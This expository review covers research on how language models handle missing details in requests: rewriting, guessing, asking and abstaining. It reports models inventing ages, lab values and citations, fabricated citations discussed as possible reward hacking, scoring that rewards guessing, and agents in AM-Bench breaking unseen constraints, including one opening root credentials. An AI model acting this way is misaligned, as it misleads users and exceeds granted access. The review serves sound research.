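### When people or known answers guide the rewriting

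HAERAE-Vision gives little evidence of how many errors a model adds when it completes a request alone, because people removed invented details from the rewritten questions before any model answered them. The paper doesn't report how many rewritten questions people had to correct, a number that would have measured those errors directly.

GPT-5.1 may also have been able to see the answer another person had given on the website, since its instructions allowed it to look up names implied by the question "or associated answer". If so, it could tell which game or product the user meant even when the question and image left this open, while a model helping the user before anyone had answered would have to guess.

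*Who is the richest club in the championship?* tested questions rewritten by models that had the correct answer. It took questions from four standard sets, used a classifier to pick out the underspecified ones, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them so that the known answer would be beyond dispute. Each model then answered the questions that the other had rewritten. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o's score for matching the words of the correct answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. The only score that fell was Gemini's on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, from 76.0% to 74.4%, but it rose there on a second measure, in which a model judged the answers.

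The researchers present these gains as an upper bound. When a rewriter is given the answer "Manchester City", the answer reveals which championship and year the user must have meant, so the rewriter is unlikely to choose the wrong ones. The researchers checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which would catch a question that contains the club's name but not one that adds several facts true only of that club.

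*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) used a stricter check. Its rewriter received the question, the correct answer and a background text from which a model had removed the answer. Another model then judged how much of the answer each question gave away, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that gave away more than the original. On a set of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

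One of their examples, from a different set of questions, shows how knowing the answer can still help. The original question is what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewritten one is in which part of the spectrum such lasers operate. "Kind" could equally have referred to the lasers' power or purpose, and a rewriter who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to choose wavelength. The researchers also discarded rewritten questions that differed too much from the originals. This keeps the test fair, but it removes many of the bad completions that a count of added errors would need to include.

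### Rewriting without the answer

Losses from rewriting become visible when a model rewrites a text without knowing the answer. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases as patients might describe them, adding worries about money or family. Other models answered a multiple-choice question about each case, either directly from the patient's account or after rewriting it as a clinical summary. Eleven open models could both write the summaries and answer the questions.

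Rewriting raised the 11 models' average accuracy on the patients' accounts from 54.7% to 58.6%. It corrected 56.8% of the cases that a model had answered correctly from a clinical version but incorrectly from the patient's. It also led to wrong answers in 19.8% of the cases that a model had answered correctly from the patient's account. These two percentages can't be compared directly because they refer to groups of different sizes. Out of every 100 accounts, the models lost about 11 correct answers (19.8% of 54.7) but ended almost 4 ahead, so they must have gained about 15. These figures are rough because the published percentages are averages over the models.

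The models were instructed to add nothing, yet 34% of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, and half of those ages were off by 8 years or more. Between 19% and 29% of the accounts, depending on their style, contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that the patient hadn't mentioned. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. The models also dropped 16 to 19% of the facts in the patients' accounts, and these omissions largely explained why their answers remained worse than those based on clinical versions. Repair can therefore create missing-information failures as well as fix them, although the invented table puts the number created at zero.

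The patients' accounts contained nearly all the facts from the start, so this study tests rewording more than the filling of gaps. So does the study by Lin and colleagues, who told their models to shorten mathematics problems. They called rewriting effective if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, ineffective if it left the answer wrong, and harmful if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

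Effective rewriting often made a hidden condition explicit. One geometry problem placed four points on the sides of a quadrilateral. The rewritten version specified that each point lay strictly between the endpoints of its side, and the model then found the right answer. When rewriting didn't help, the errors were mostly ones that no change of wording could fix, such as slips in arithmetic.

In one harmful case, the original problem gave the numbers of people who had joined a football club, a table tennis club, or either. The model correctly calculated a 0.8 chance that a member of the football club also played table tennis. Rewriting shortened the problem and removed all the numbers. The model then detected that the data were missing, made up a group of 100 people, and wrongly answered one third.

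The effect of rewriting depended heavily on how consistently the model answered the original problem. On OlympiadBench problems where Qwen3-8B's first two answers agreed, rewriting lowered its accuracy from 63.4% to 61.1%. On problems where its answers disagreed in two successive pairs of attempts, rewriting raised accuracy from 4.1% to 27.8%. The researchers therefore rewrote only the problems with persistent disagreement. In the invented example, a similar filter might have kept repair from spoiling the 2 reports.

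Such a filter is harder to build for search. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, asked a small model, Ministral 8B, to make search queries clearer and add "relevant context". After rewriting, search results were worse for 225 of 648 finance questions, better for 122 and about the same for 301. In one of the worst cases, "How does 'taking over payments' work?" became a question about e-commerce platforms, although the user was asking about personal finance. Some rewrites made results worse without adding a false detail. Changing "transfer stock" to "rollover stock" ruined one search because the relevant document used only the word "transfer".

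When Kotte told the model to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, 23.6% of the queries got worse, compared with 42.4% when the model could expand queries freely. A classifier was only slightly better than chance at predicting which queries rewriting would harm. Rewriting worked better for queries about COVID-19, where 30 of 50 improved and 16 got worse, partly because the model replaced older names for the virus with the one used in most documents.

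Training can also improve the ratio of corrected to spoiled answers. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions in several languages before another attempt at answering them. It corrected 402 wrong answers and spoiled 110 right ones, a ratio of nearly four to one. Kotte's untrained rewriter corrected only about half as many answers as it spoiled on finance questions, but the tasks are too different to show how much of the improvement is due to training.

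### Descriptions that are easier to find but less faithful

All these counts depend on what the evaluator accepts as a success. For example, people looking for a dataset usually search its metadata (the title, description and keywords) rather than the data, so a fuller description can make the dataset easier to find even if parts of the description are unsupported. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Faithful or Findable?*, measured both effects on about 1,000 datasets.

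The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini improve the metadata in two ways. In one, they gave it only the existing metadata. In the other, they also gave it a profile that a program had extracted from the data, listing the kinds of record and how often each property occurred. They then ran 37 searches with two search methods and scored the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 1. For 150 of the datasets, they also had a model split the new metadata into claims and judge each one against the available evidence.

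| Metadata | Keyword search score | Search-by-meaning score | Supported claims | Contradicted claims | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.449 | 0.563 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rewritten from the original metadata | 0.478 | 0.577 | 52.8% | 5.2% | 33.4% |
| Rewritten with the data profile | 0.464 | 0.565 | 81.5% | 0.6% | 12.4% |

(The remaining claims were partly supported.)

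Free rewriting gave the best search scores and the least faithful descriptions. Terrenzi and Ayvaz suggest that some of the improvement came from unsupported details, since an invented keyword can match a user's query just as well as a true one. The search gains are small for a test with 37 searches, but the difference in faithfulness is large.

Part of that difference comes from how the researchers judged the claims. They compared the freely rewritten metadata only with the original metadata, but compared the version written with the profile against both the original metadata and the profile. A claim that the profile would have confirmed could therefore count as unsupported in the freely rewritten version but supported in the other. The rate of contradicted claims, which was about nine times higher without the profile, is harder to explain this way.

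A search score counts a success whenever the dataset appears near the top of the results, so an invented keyword that puts it there raises the score. The person searching discovers the error only after opening the data.

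## Why models fill gaps instead of marking them

A model that lacks a detail can ask for it, leave a placeholder or guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the subject from factual questions to measure how often models guess. Models may guess because of how developers score them, how people rate their replies during training, and how users word their requests.

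### Questions without their subject

The researchers took 142 questions from standard tests and wrote a second version of each that leaves out the subject's name but has the same correct answer. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions in May 2026: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

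| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models answered 98.3% of the full questions but only 66.3% of the incomplete ones. Wrong answers therefore fell by four points overall, even though the answers the models did give were wrong more often. A different mix of questions doesn't explain the higher error rate. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of the same question, 97 went from right to wrong and only 20 went from wrong to right.

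The models seldom showed that they were guessing. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think" in 27.3% of cases, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to full questions, but this difference could be due to chance.

The exact rates depend on the test. Some shortened questions still hinted strongly at the answer, and 14 of the 142 referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even the full versions of those 14 were defective. Without them, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged the models from asking anything.

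Gemma is the only family in the study with both an older and a newer model. Gemma 4 asked for clarification or declined about as often as Gemma 3 (32.4% and 33.1%), but its answers to incomplete questions were wrong less often (50.0% against 60.0%). It also hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice Gemma 3's share. The study included no proprietary models.

Two of the researchers in Sadi and colleagues' study graded the replies, and at first they marked many clarification requests as wrong answers. The team had to relabel 247 replies that only asked for information or declined to answer. Most benchmarks deliberately grade such replies as wrong.

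### Scoring that never punishes a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing when grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under this rule, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, while saying "I don't know" or asking the user a question earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right.

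The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so their choices can favour guessing even if nobody rewards it deliberately.

Some measures of bug report repair reward filling gaps even more. ImproBR's structural score, for example, gives full credit for a false entry and no credit for a field left blank.

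Kalai and colleagues also trace the guesses to a model's initial training, which teaches it to produce probable text. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that a model with only this training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

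That prediction doesn't cover most gaps in user input, because the researchers define an error by the prompt and the response alone. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, the mistake depends on what the user meant, and the researchers say their definition excludes it. The scoring argument still applies to such cases, because it doesn't depend on why the model is uncertain. A model gains as much from guessing which laptop the user means as from guessing a birthday it doesn't know.

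In a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. They tried this with four proprietary models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The shares below follow from their published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

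| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | No answer with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who compared only the "Correct" columns would reject it. When the researchers stated in the prompt how they would score errors and blanks, the safeguard improved every model's score under every rule they tried.

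The models also declined more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, so they can adjust how much they guess, but they didn't adjust enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when an error lost them three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

These are the closest results for stronger models, and they vary widely. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, while Gemini 3 Pro left almost none. But SimpleQA tests what a model knows, not whether it notices that the user has left something out. On the latter, Kalai and colleagues offer only an anecdote. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, without saying where they had seen it. Each model gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked for context. All these models now have successors, and the results don't show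 whether the newer models ask more often.

### Whether a different score changes the behaviour

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the scoring explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, always computes a next word and has no internal way to withhold one. Where its training text is sparse, it continues with something plausible. They say rewards can change the style of the output but not this process, so a model can abstain reliably only with a separate system that checks each claim against a store of facts and blocks the ones that fail.

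*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some errors, and that scoring that rewards guessing adds more.

Changing the score during training is the best way to find out how much scoring matters. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) did this with four small open models and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but in the standard version only correct answers earned a reward.

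The researchers then tested the models on problems that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. After standard training, the four models declined at most 2% of them. The changed version of the training made 10% of the problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" on those. After this training, the three larger models declined 73%, 75% and 90% of the unanswerable test problems, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined 1%.

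In one altered problem, someone has erased a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers, and the problem no longer gives enough information to identify the erased number. A model with standard training assumed the run contained 18 numbers and answered 37. After the changed training, the same model worked out that neither the starting number nor the length was known, and replied "I don't know". Assuming there were 18 numbers is the same kind of error as inventing a menu setting in a bug report.

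The change also lowered accuracy on problems that did have answers, mostly by five points or less, though by 3 to 10 points on one set of only 40 problems. The benefit extended beyond mathematics, since all four models also declined to answer more of the factual questions that nobody can answer.

This is strong evidence against the claim that incentives affect only style. "I don't know" is itself a sequence of words, and a model can learn when to produce it. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that training can teach abstention as a pattern, but they deny that the model can identify when it is warranted. The larger models in this experiment often could, at least in mathematics. The objection still partly holds for incomplete input, because training can only teach a model to detect that the user's version number is missing, not supply the number.

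Declining is also a poor response when the user could supply the missing detail. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a clarification request most, then an answer that depends on an openly stated condition, then abstention, and penalises unsupported assumptions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards abstention on underspecified questions but penalises it on well-defined ones, so a model can't score well by declining everything.

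### Raters who see one reply at a time

Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters compare replies to the same message, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues conjectured that having raters judge single replies discourages clarification requests. The rater sees that a question leaves the user without an answer, but doesn't see the benefit in the next reply. The rater also may not know what the user wanted, so an answer based on a wrong assumption can look good.

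The researchers used a model to classify 600 real requests to chatbots and found that more than 23% lacked something important. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, answered most such requests directly. This behavior fits the conjecture and the scoring explanation equally well.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested the idea by changing what the ratings measure. They simulated several users who asked the same question but meant different things by it, such as different sports by "football". When a model asked for clarification, each simulated user replied, and the model then gave its final answer. The researchers preferred the first reply that led the most users to the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, they preferred the direct answer, which discouraged needless questions.

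Three small base models scored 4 to 5% higher with this training than with training on single replies, on a measure that compares the model's answers with the ones the users expected. The gain is modest, but it shows that looking one exchange ahead can teach a model to ask useful questions. Both the users and the preferences were simulated, so the result doesn't show that human raters caused the guessing in commercial models.

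Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to test questions. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong one by 22.6% on average. A language model trained with such reward models would learn to leave out hedges.

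This only partly supports the preference explanation, because it shows how reward models score hedges, not how people respond to clarification requests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' preferences differ systematically from human ones. For example, reward models favoured vague statements much more than people did. The low scores for hedging may therefore come from the raters' preferences or from the way reward models generalise, but training on those scores discourages hedging in either case.

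### When the request asks for every field

A simpler explanation is that people ask for complete output. When a user requests a bug report with steps, expected behaviour and environment, the format has no place to mark something as unknown. The model may fill in the environment simply because the user asked for it.

Academic citations are a good test case because a request for two references resembles a form with two empty fields, and researchers can check whether the references exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Three of the versions were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other nine had been trained further to follow instructions.

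When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the nine trained versions. In the three base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because base models often ignore such requests. Following the original study plan more strictly, which left some suspect citations unchecked, gave a smaller rise in the trained versions, from 31.7% to 57.2%.

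Asking for citations also tends to produce a longer reply, which gives the model more chances to make errors. To separate the two effects, Naboulsi used another prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The trained versions fabricated citations in about 45% of those replies, so length explains part of the rise, but the request for citations explains more of it.

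Telling the model that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation had the opposite effect. With that instruction, 31.9% of replies included a citation, compared with 67.7% for the plain question. The "SPECIFY" rule in *What Users Leave Unsaid* also gives the model something acceptable to write in the gap.

The study also compared the same models at successive stages of training, so it offers evidence about preference training. After training on example answers, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's. After preference training, they were about 17 times the base model's, and they didn't rise further in the final stage. Most of the increase came before any training on preferences, although the example answers may also reflect a preference for complete replies. Naboulsi concludes that the models may be exploiting a reward for looking well sourced, but that simply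 following instructions could explain the same results.

### How added details multiply the risk

Fabrication rose partly because replies contained more citations. The study counted a reply as fabricated if even one of its citations was false, and the request raised the average number of citations per reply from 0.87 to 1.48. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of the request shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

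The same thing happens when a model fills in a bug report, as with the twelve-step fault in the discussion of ImproBR. In general, if each of *n* added details is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all are right with probability

*p*ⁿ.

If each detail a model fills in has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 60% for ten details (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% for twenty. For all ten to be right 90% of the time, each must be right about 99% of the time.

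How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the details. If a report lists ten separate facts about a fault, on average 9.5 of them are right, and one false fact may leave the other nine useful. But steps to reproduce a fault must be followed in order, so a developer who can't find the menu in step 3 never gets to step 4.

Errors in a real report are seldom independent, because several details can rest on one assumption. Suppose a model correctly identifies the user's version of a program in 96% of reports. When it has the right version, each of ten menu steps is right 99% of the time, and when it doesn't, all ten are wrong. Each step is still right about 95% of the time overall, but the chance that all ten are right is now 0.96 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.87.

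If each of ten details in a report has a 0.95 probability of being right, the probability that all ten are right is between 0.50 and 0.95, depending on how the errors are distributed across reports. It is 0.95 if the details are always right or wrong together, and 0.50 if no report contains more than one error, because the errors then affect as many reports as possible.

BugScribe's results show how misleading it can be to assume that errors are independent. With GPT-5.4, it supplied 88.8% of the required steps, and the average report needed 12.5. If the omissions had been independent, only about 23% of reports of that length would have contained every step, yet Mobilerun succeeded in 68.3% of its attempts. Mobilerun could work around some omissions, and the omissions probably also clustered in the worst reports. False steps can cluster in the same way.

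Clustered errors leave more reports entirely correct but make the others worse. In the program version example, a report based on the wrong version has ten false steps instead of one. These steps are harder to spot because they are consistent with each other. A model that tries again may also repeat the same misinterpretation.

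## When to fill a gap, ask the user or leave it open

A wrong guess about the program version can make ten steps wrong, when one reply from the user might have been enough to get them all right. Whether a model should guess depends on how likely it is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone is available to answer a question.

### A rule for one missing detail

Suppose a bug report lacks one detail. To the reader, a correct detail is worth *b*, a wrong one is worth −*w*, and a blank is worth 0. If the model fills the gap correctly with probability *p*, filling it is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Asking the user takes time and causes annoyance, which reduces the value by *a*. If we assume for now that asking always yields the right answer, it is worth *b* − *a*.

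Filling therefore beats a blank when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*w*, which rearranges to

*p* > *w*/(*b* + *w*).

Asking beats filling when *b* − *a* > *pb* − (1 − *p*)*w*, which simplifies to

*a* < (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*).

The right-hand side is the chance of an error multiplied by the difference between having a right detail and a wrong one. Asking must also be better than leaving the gap open, so *a* must be less than *b*.

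If *b* = 1 and *w* = 4, a wrong detail does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and the model should fill the gap only if *p* is above 4/5, or 0.8. A model with a 70% chance of being right would usually help, but on average its guesses would do 0.5 more harm than good (0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). At *p* = 0.9, filling the gap does 0.5 more good than harm on average, and asking is still better if the harm from asking is less than 0.5.

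| Chance that the guess is right | Average value of filling | Ask if asking costs less than | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.50 | 1.00 | Leave blank |
| 0.70 | −0.50 | 1.00 | Leave blank |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Fill |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Fill |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Fill |

If *w* is 0, the threshold for filling is also 0 and every guess beats a blank, which is how most benchmarks score answers.

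The harm from a wrong guess also varies between details in the same report. In the export report, a wrong menu path may do about as much harm as a right one does good, so a guess is worthwhile if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If naming the wrong laptop does 19 times as much harm as naming the right one does good, the model needs to be more than 95% sure before naming one.

A model can also lower *w* by marking its guesses. If writing "File menu (assumed; please check)" reduces the harm of an error from 4 to 1, the threshold for filling falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But the reader has to check the marked guesses, so a report full of such notes isn't much better than one full of placeholders.

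### Where the rule breaks down

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. If a model estimates *p* at 90% when the true figure is 70%, the calculated gain is 0.5 per detail, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.5. A developer can estimate *p* for common kinds of detail by checking past completions, but an average for menu paths is a poor guide to a particular menu path. And if a model doesn't detect a gap, it won't estimate *p* for it.

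Users may not know the answer either. Let *r* be the chance that the user can supply it, and suppose that the model falls back on its guess when the user can't. Asking is then worthwhile only if

*a* < *r*(1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.4, the highest penalty at which asking is worthwhile falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This still assumes that the user's answers are correct and that the model uses them properly, which it sometimes fails to do.

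Sometimes the model can't ask anyone. When it repairs thousands of old bug reports overnight, for example, and the reporters have moved on, it can only fill each gap or leave it open. The threshold of *w*/(*b* + *w*) matters most in these cases, because no later reply will correct a bad guess.

The rule also treats each gap separately, although one answer can settle several. In the earlier example, the model assigns 96% probability to its guess about the user's version, and ten menu steps depend on that guess. If only one step depended on it, asking would be worthwhile only if the burden of asking were below 0.2 (0.04 × 5). With all ten, the threshold rises to 2. A model that can ask only one question should usually ask about the fact that most of its other guesses depend on.

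### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, shows how the effect of a gap depends on what is missing. The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with one full version and six incomplete versions. Every model attempted each version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and carry out its tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs.

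A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required output and carried out the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent kept to the constraints, such as limits on which data it could open. A run succeeded only if it was both complete and compliant. The researchers judged every run against the constraints of the full version, even if the agent hadn't seen them.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
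|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

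Unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 points on average, which anyone looking at the results would notice. Unclear constraints reduced compliance by 73 points, but this is much easier to miss because the agents still finished most of those runs. In a task about server logs, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model produced the same report, byte for byte, in 12 runs with full or ambiguous constraints. It had broken the constraints in five of those runs, but nobody could have identified them from the report.

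A careful person might suspect some of the rules that the agent never saw, so failing it for breaking them may be less harsh than it seems. In a task about creating a storage bucket, the model GLM-5.3 finished all three runs of the full version without opening the root credentials, a set of highly privileged login details. When the researchers left out the restriction, it opened them in all three runs.

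Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced a run's result, whenever the agent had asked a question, with the same system's average on the full version of the task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but raised average compliance by only 4.5 points, to 30.1%, when constraints were unclear.

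The estimate for constraints is low because the agents asked no questions in roughly 95% of runs, so there was no answer to help them. Where constraints were missing and an agent asked a question, the estimated success rate was 64.8%, but those runs contained only 4.2% of the failures that full information could have prevented. Even these small gains may be overestimated, because the method assumes that the answer restores everything missing and ignores any violation the agent committed before it asked.

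An agent with no goal has nothing to work towards, so it has a reason to ask. An agent that is missing a constraint can carry on as if it had everything it needed, which in terms of the rule means acting as though *p* were 1. The same can happen with a bug report, where an empty steps section is obvious but a wrong assumption about which laptop failed is not.

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. With the NullClaw harness, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete input, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of these runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw. A developer can therefore change how often a model asks without retraining it. Agents with NullClaw also asked about 6 percentage points more often than the others when nothing was missing, so some of the extra questions were unnecessary.

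### What asking achieves

AM-Bench only estimates the benefit of answers, so experiments in which a model receives replies are better evidence. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) ran one on software bugs from SWE-benchVerified. They had GPT-5 remove information from each bug report, then let a model write questions about the shortened version. Another copy of GPT-5, which could see the full report, played the user and answered the questions. A coding agent then received the answers and tried to fix the bug.

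The researchers also trained a small model, CLARITI, to write the questions. Rewarding it whenever the agent fixed a fault would have required a long agent run for every set of questions, so they based the reward on the questions instead. The reward was higher if the questions didn't ask for something already in the report, weren't generic, could be answered from the full report, and concerned information that mattered for the agent's work. The researchers weighted this last criterion by how well each kind of information had predicted success in 700 earlier runs. Error messages were the best predictor, although the uncertainty ranges for the different kinds overlapped.

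| Who wrote the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the performance the agent had lost because of missing information. CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 faults, so the two were about equally useful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About a quarter of CLARITI's questions concerned error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

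One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces were explicit characters or "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that few users would know. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions.

Most of the questions CLARITI and GPT-5 asked still didn't uncover missing information. Both scored about 0.37 for answerability, which is roughly the share of questions that asked for missing information the full report contained. A real user might know more than the report included, or less. If *r* is near 0.37, a question has to be more than twice as valuable to justify the same burden on the user.

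When the researchers trained CLARITI without the reward for answerability, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That conclusion is open to doubt. This version's answerability score (0.341) was almost the same as GPT-5 nano's (0.339), yet the agent fixed 29.6% of the faults with GPT-5 nano's questions, so something else about the questions must also have mattered.

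Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to give an existing model a checklist of what to ask. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes AGOPS, a system that writes such checklists. One model receives an incomplete request, its reference answer and a draft checklist, and uses them to write a fuller request. A second model tries to answer the fuller request without seeing the reference answer. AGOPS then revises the checklist based on how well the second model did, and repeats the process. Its checklist for short programming tasks includes the exact order of a function's inputs, whether the function may alter them, and what it should return in special cases.

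Models given the checklist in their instructions could ask for whatever a request lacked. After ten turns, this improved results by about 33 percentage points on incomplete programming tasks and 14 on incomplete arithmetic problems. Ten turns is a lot to expect of someone who wants a short program, and the study included no real users. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions could be answered.

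AGOPS can also help users write better requests before they send them. In simulations, GPT-4.1 mini solved 87.6% of the programming tasks from requests written this way, compared with 33.9% from the incomplete descriptions and 77.0% from the benchmark's complete ones. Richter and colleagues say the requests did better than the complete descriptions because those descriptions still had gaps. A user following the checklist would probably gain less, because the model that wrote the simulated requests had seen the correct program. AGOPS rejected requests that copied too much of the answer, but its filter can miss a paraphrase.

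In the same study, trying to fix incomplete requests without asking the user led to many more wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini at first declined to answer 94.6% of the incomplete arithmetic problems and got 1.1% right. The researchers then used GEPA, a standard method, to find instructions that would improve its accuracy. With the new instructions, the model declined only 15.8% but still got just 1.2% right, which implies that wrong answers rose from about 4% to 83%. The new instructions mostly made the model guess, because the requests still lacked the information it needed.

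### When people write the missing requirements themselves

Clarifying questions may be unnecessary if the user thinks through the details in advance. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this by having 72 people write a Python program with ChatGPT-4o. Some wrote a function that suggests meeting times, and others wrote one that checks whether resources can meet a set of requests. Both task descriptions left important points open. For example, the meeting task referred to "typical working hours" without defining them.

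A third of the participants started straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest completed a longer template that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases and how it should choose between equally valid results. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

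| | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed tests (of 33) | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Failure rate on tests of what must always be true | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Participants' error in predicting their test results | 22.8 points too high | 5.7 points too high | 22.2 points too low |

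The full template reduced failures by 47.2% and failures from unsupported assumptions by 59.5%, while the light one reduced failures by only 8.7%. A box labelled "Constraints" evidently does little to help someone who doesn't know which constraints matter. The full template listed the kinds of rules people tend to forget, much as a good clarification request does.

The result is promising but less certain than it looks from the percentages. The number of failures differed clearly between the three groups, but in a model that adjusted for the task, the benefit of the full template was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All participants had studied requirements engineering, so they already knew how to write such rules. Only one of the 24 people with the full template passed every test.

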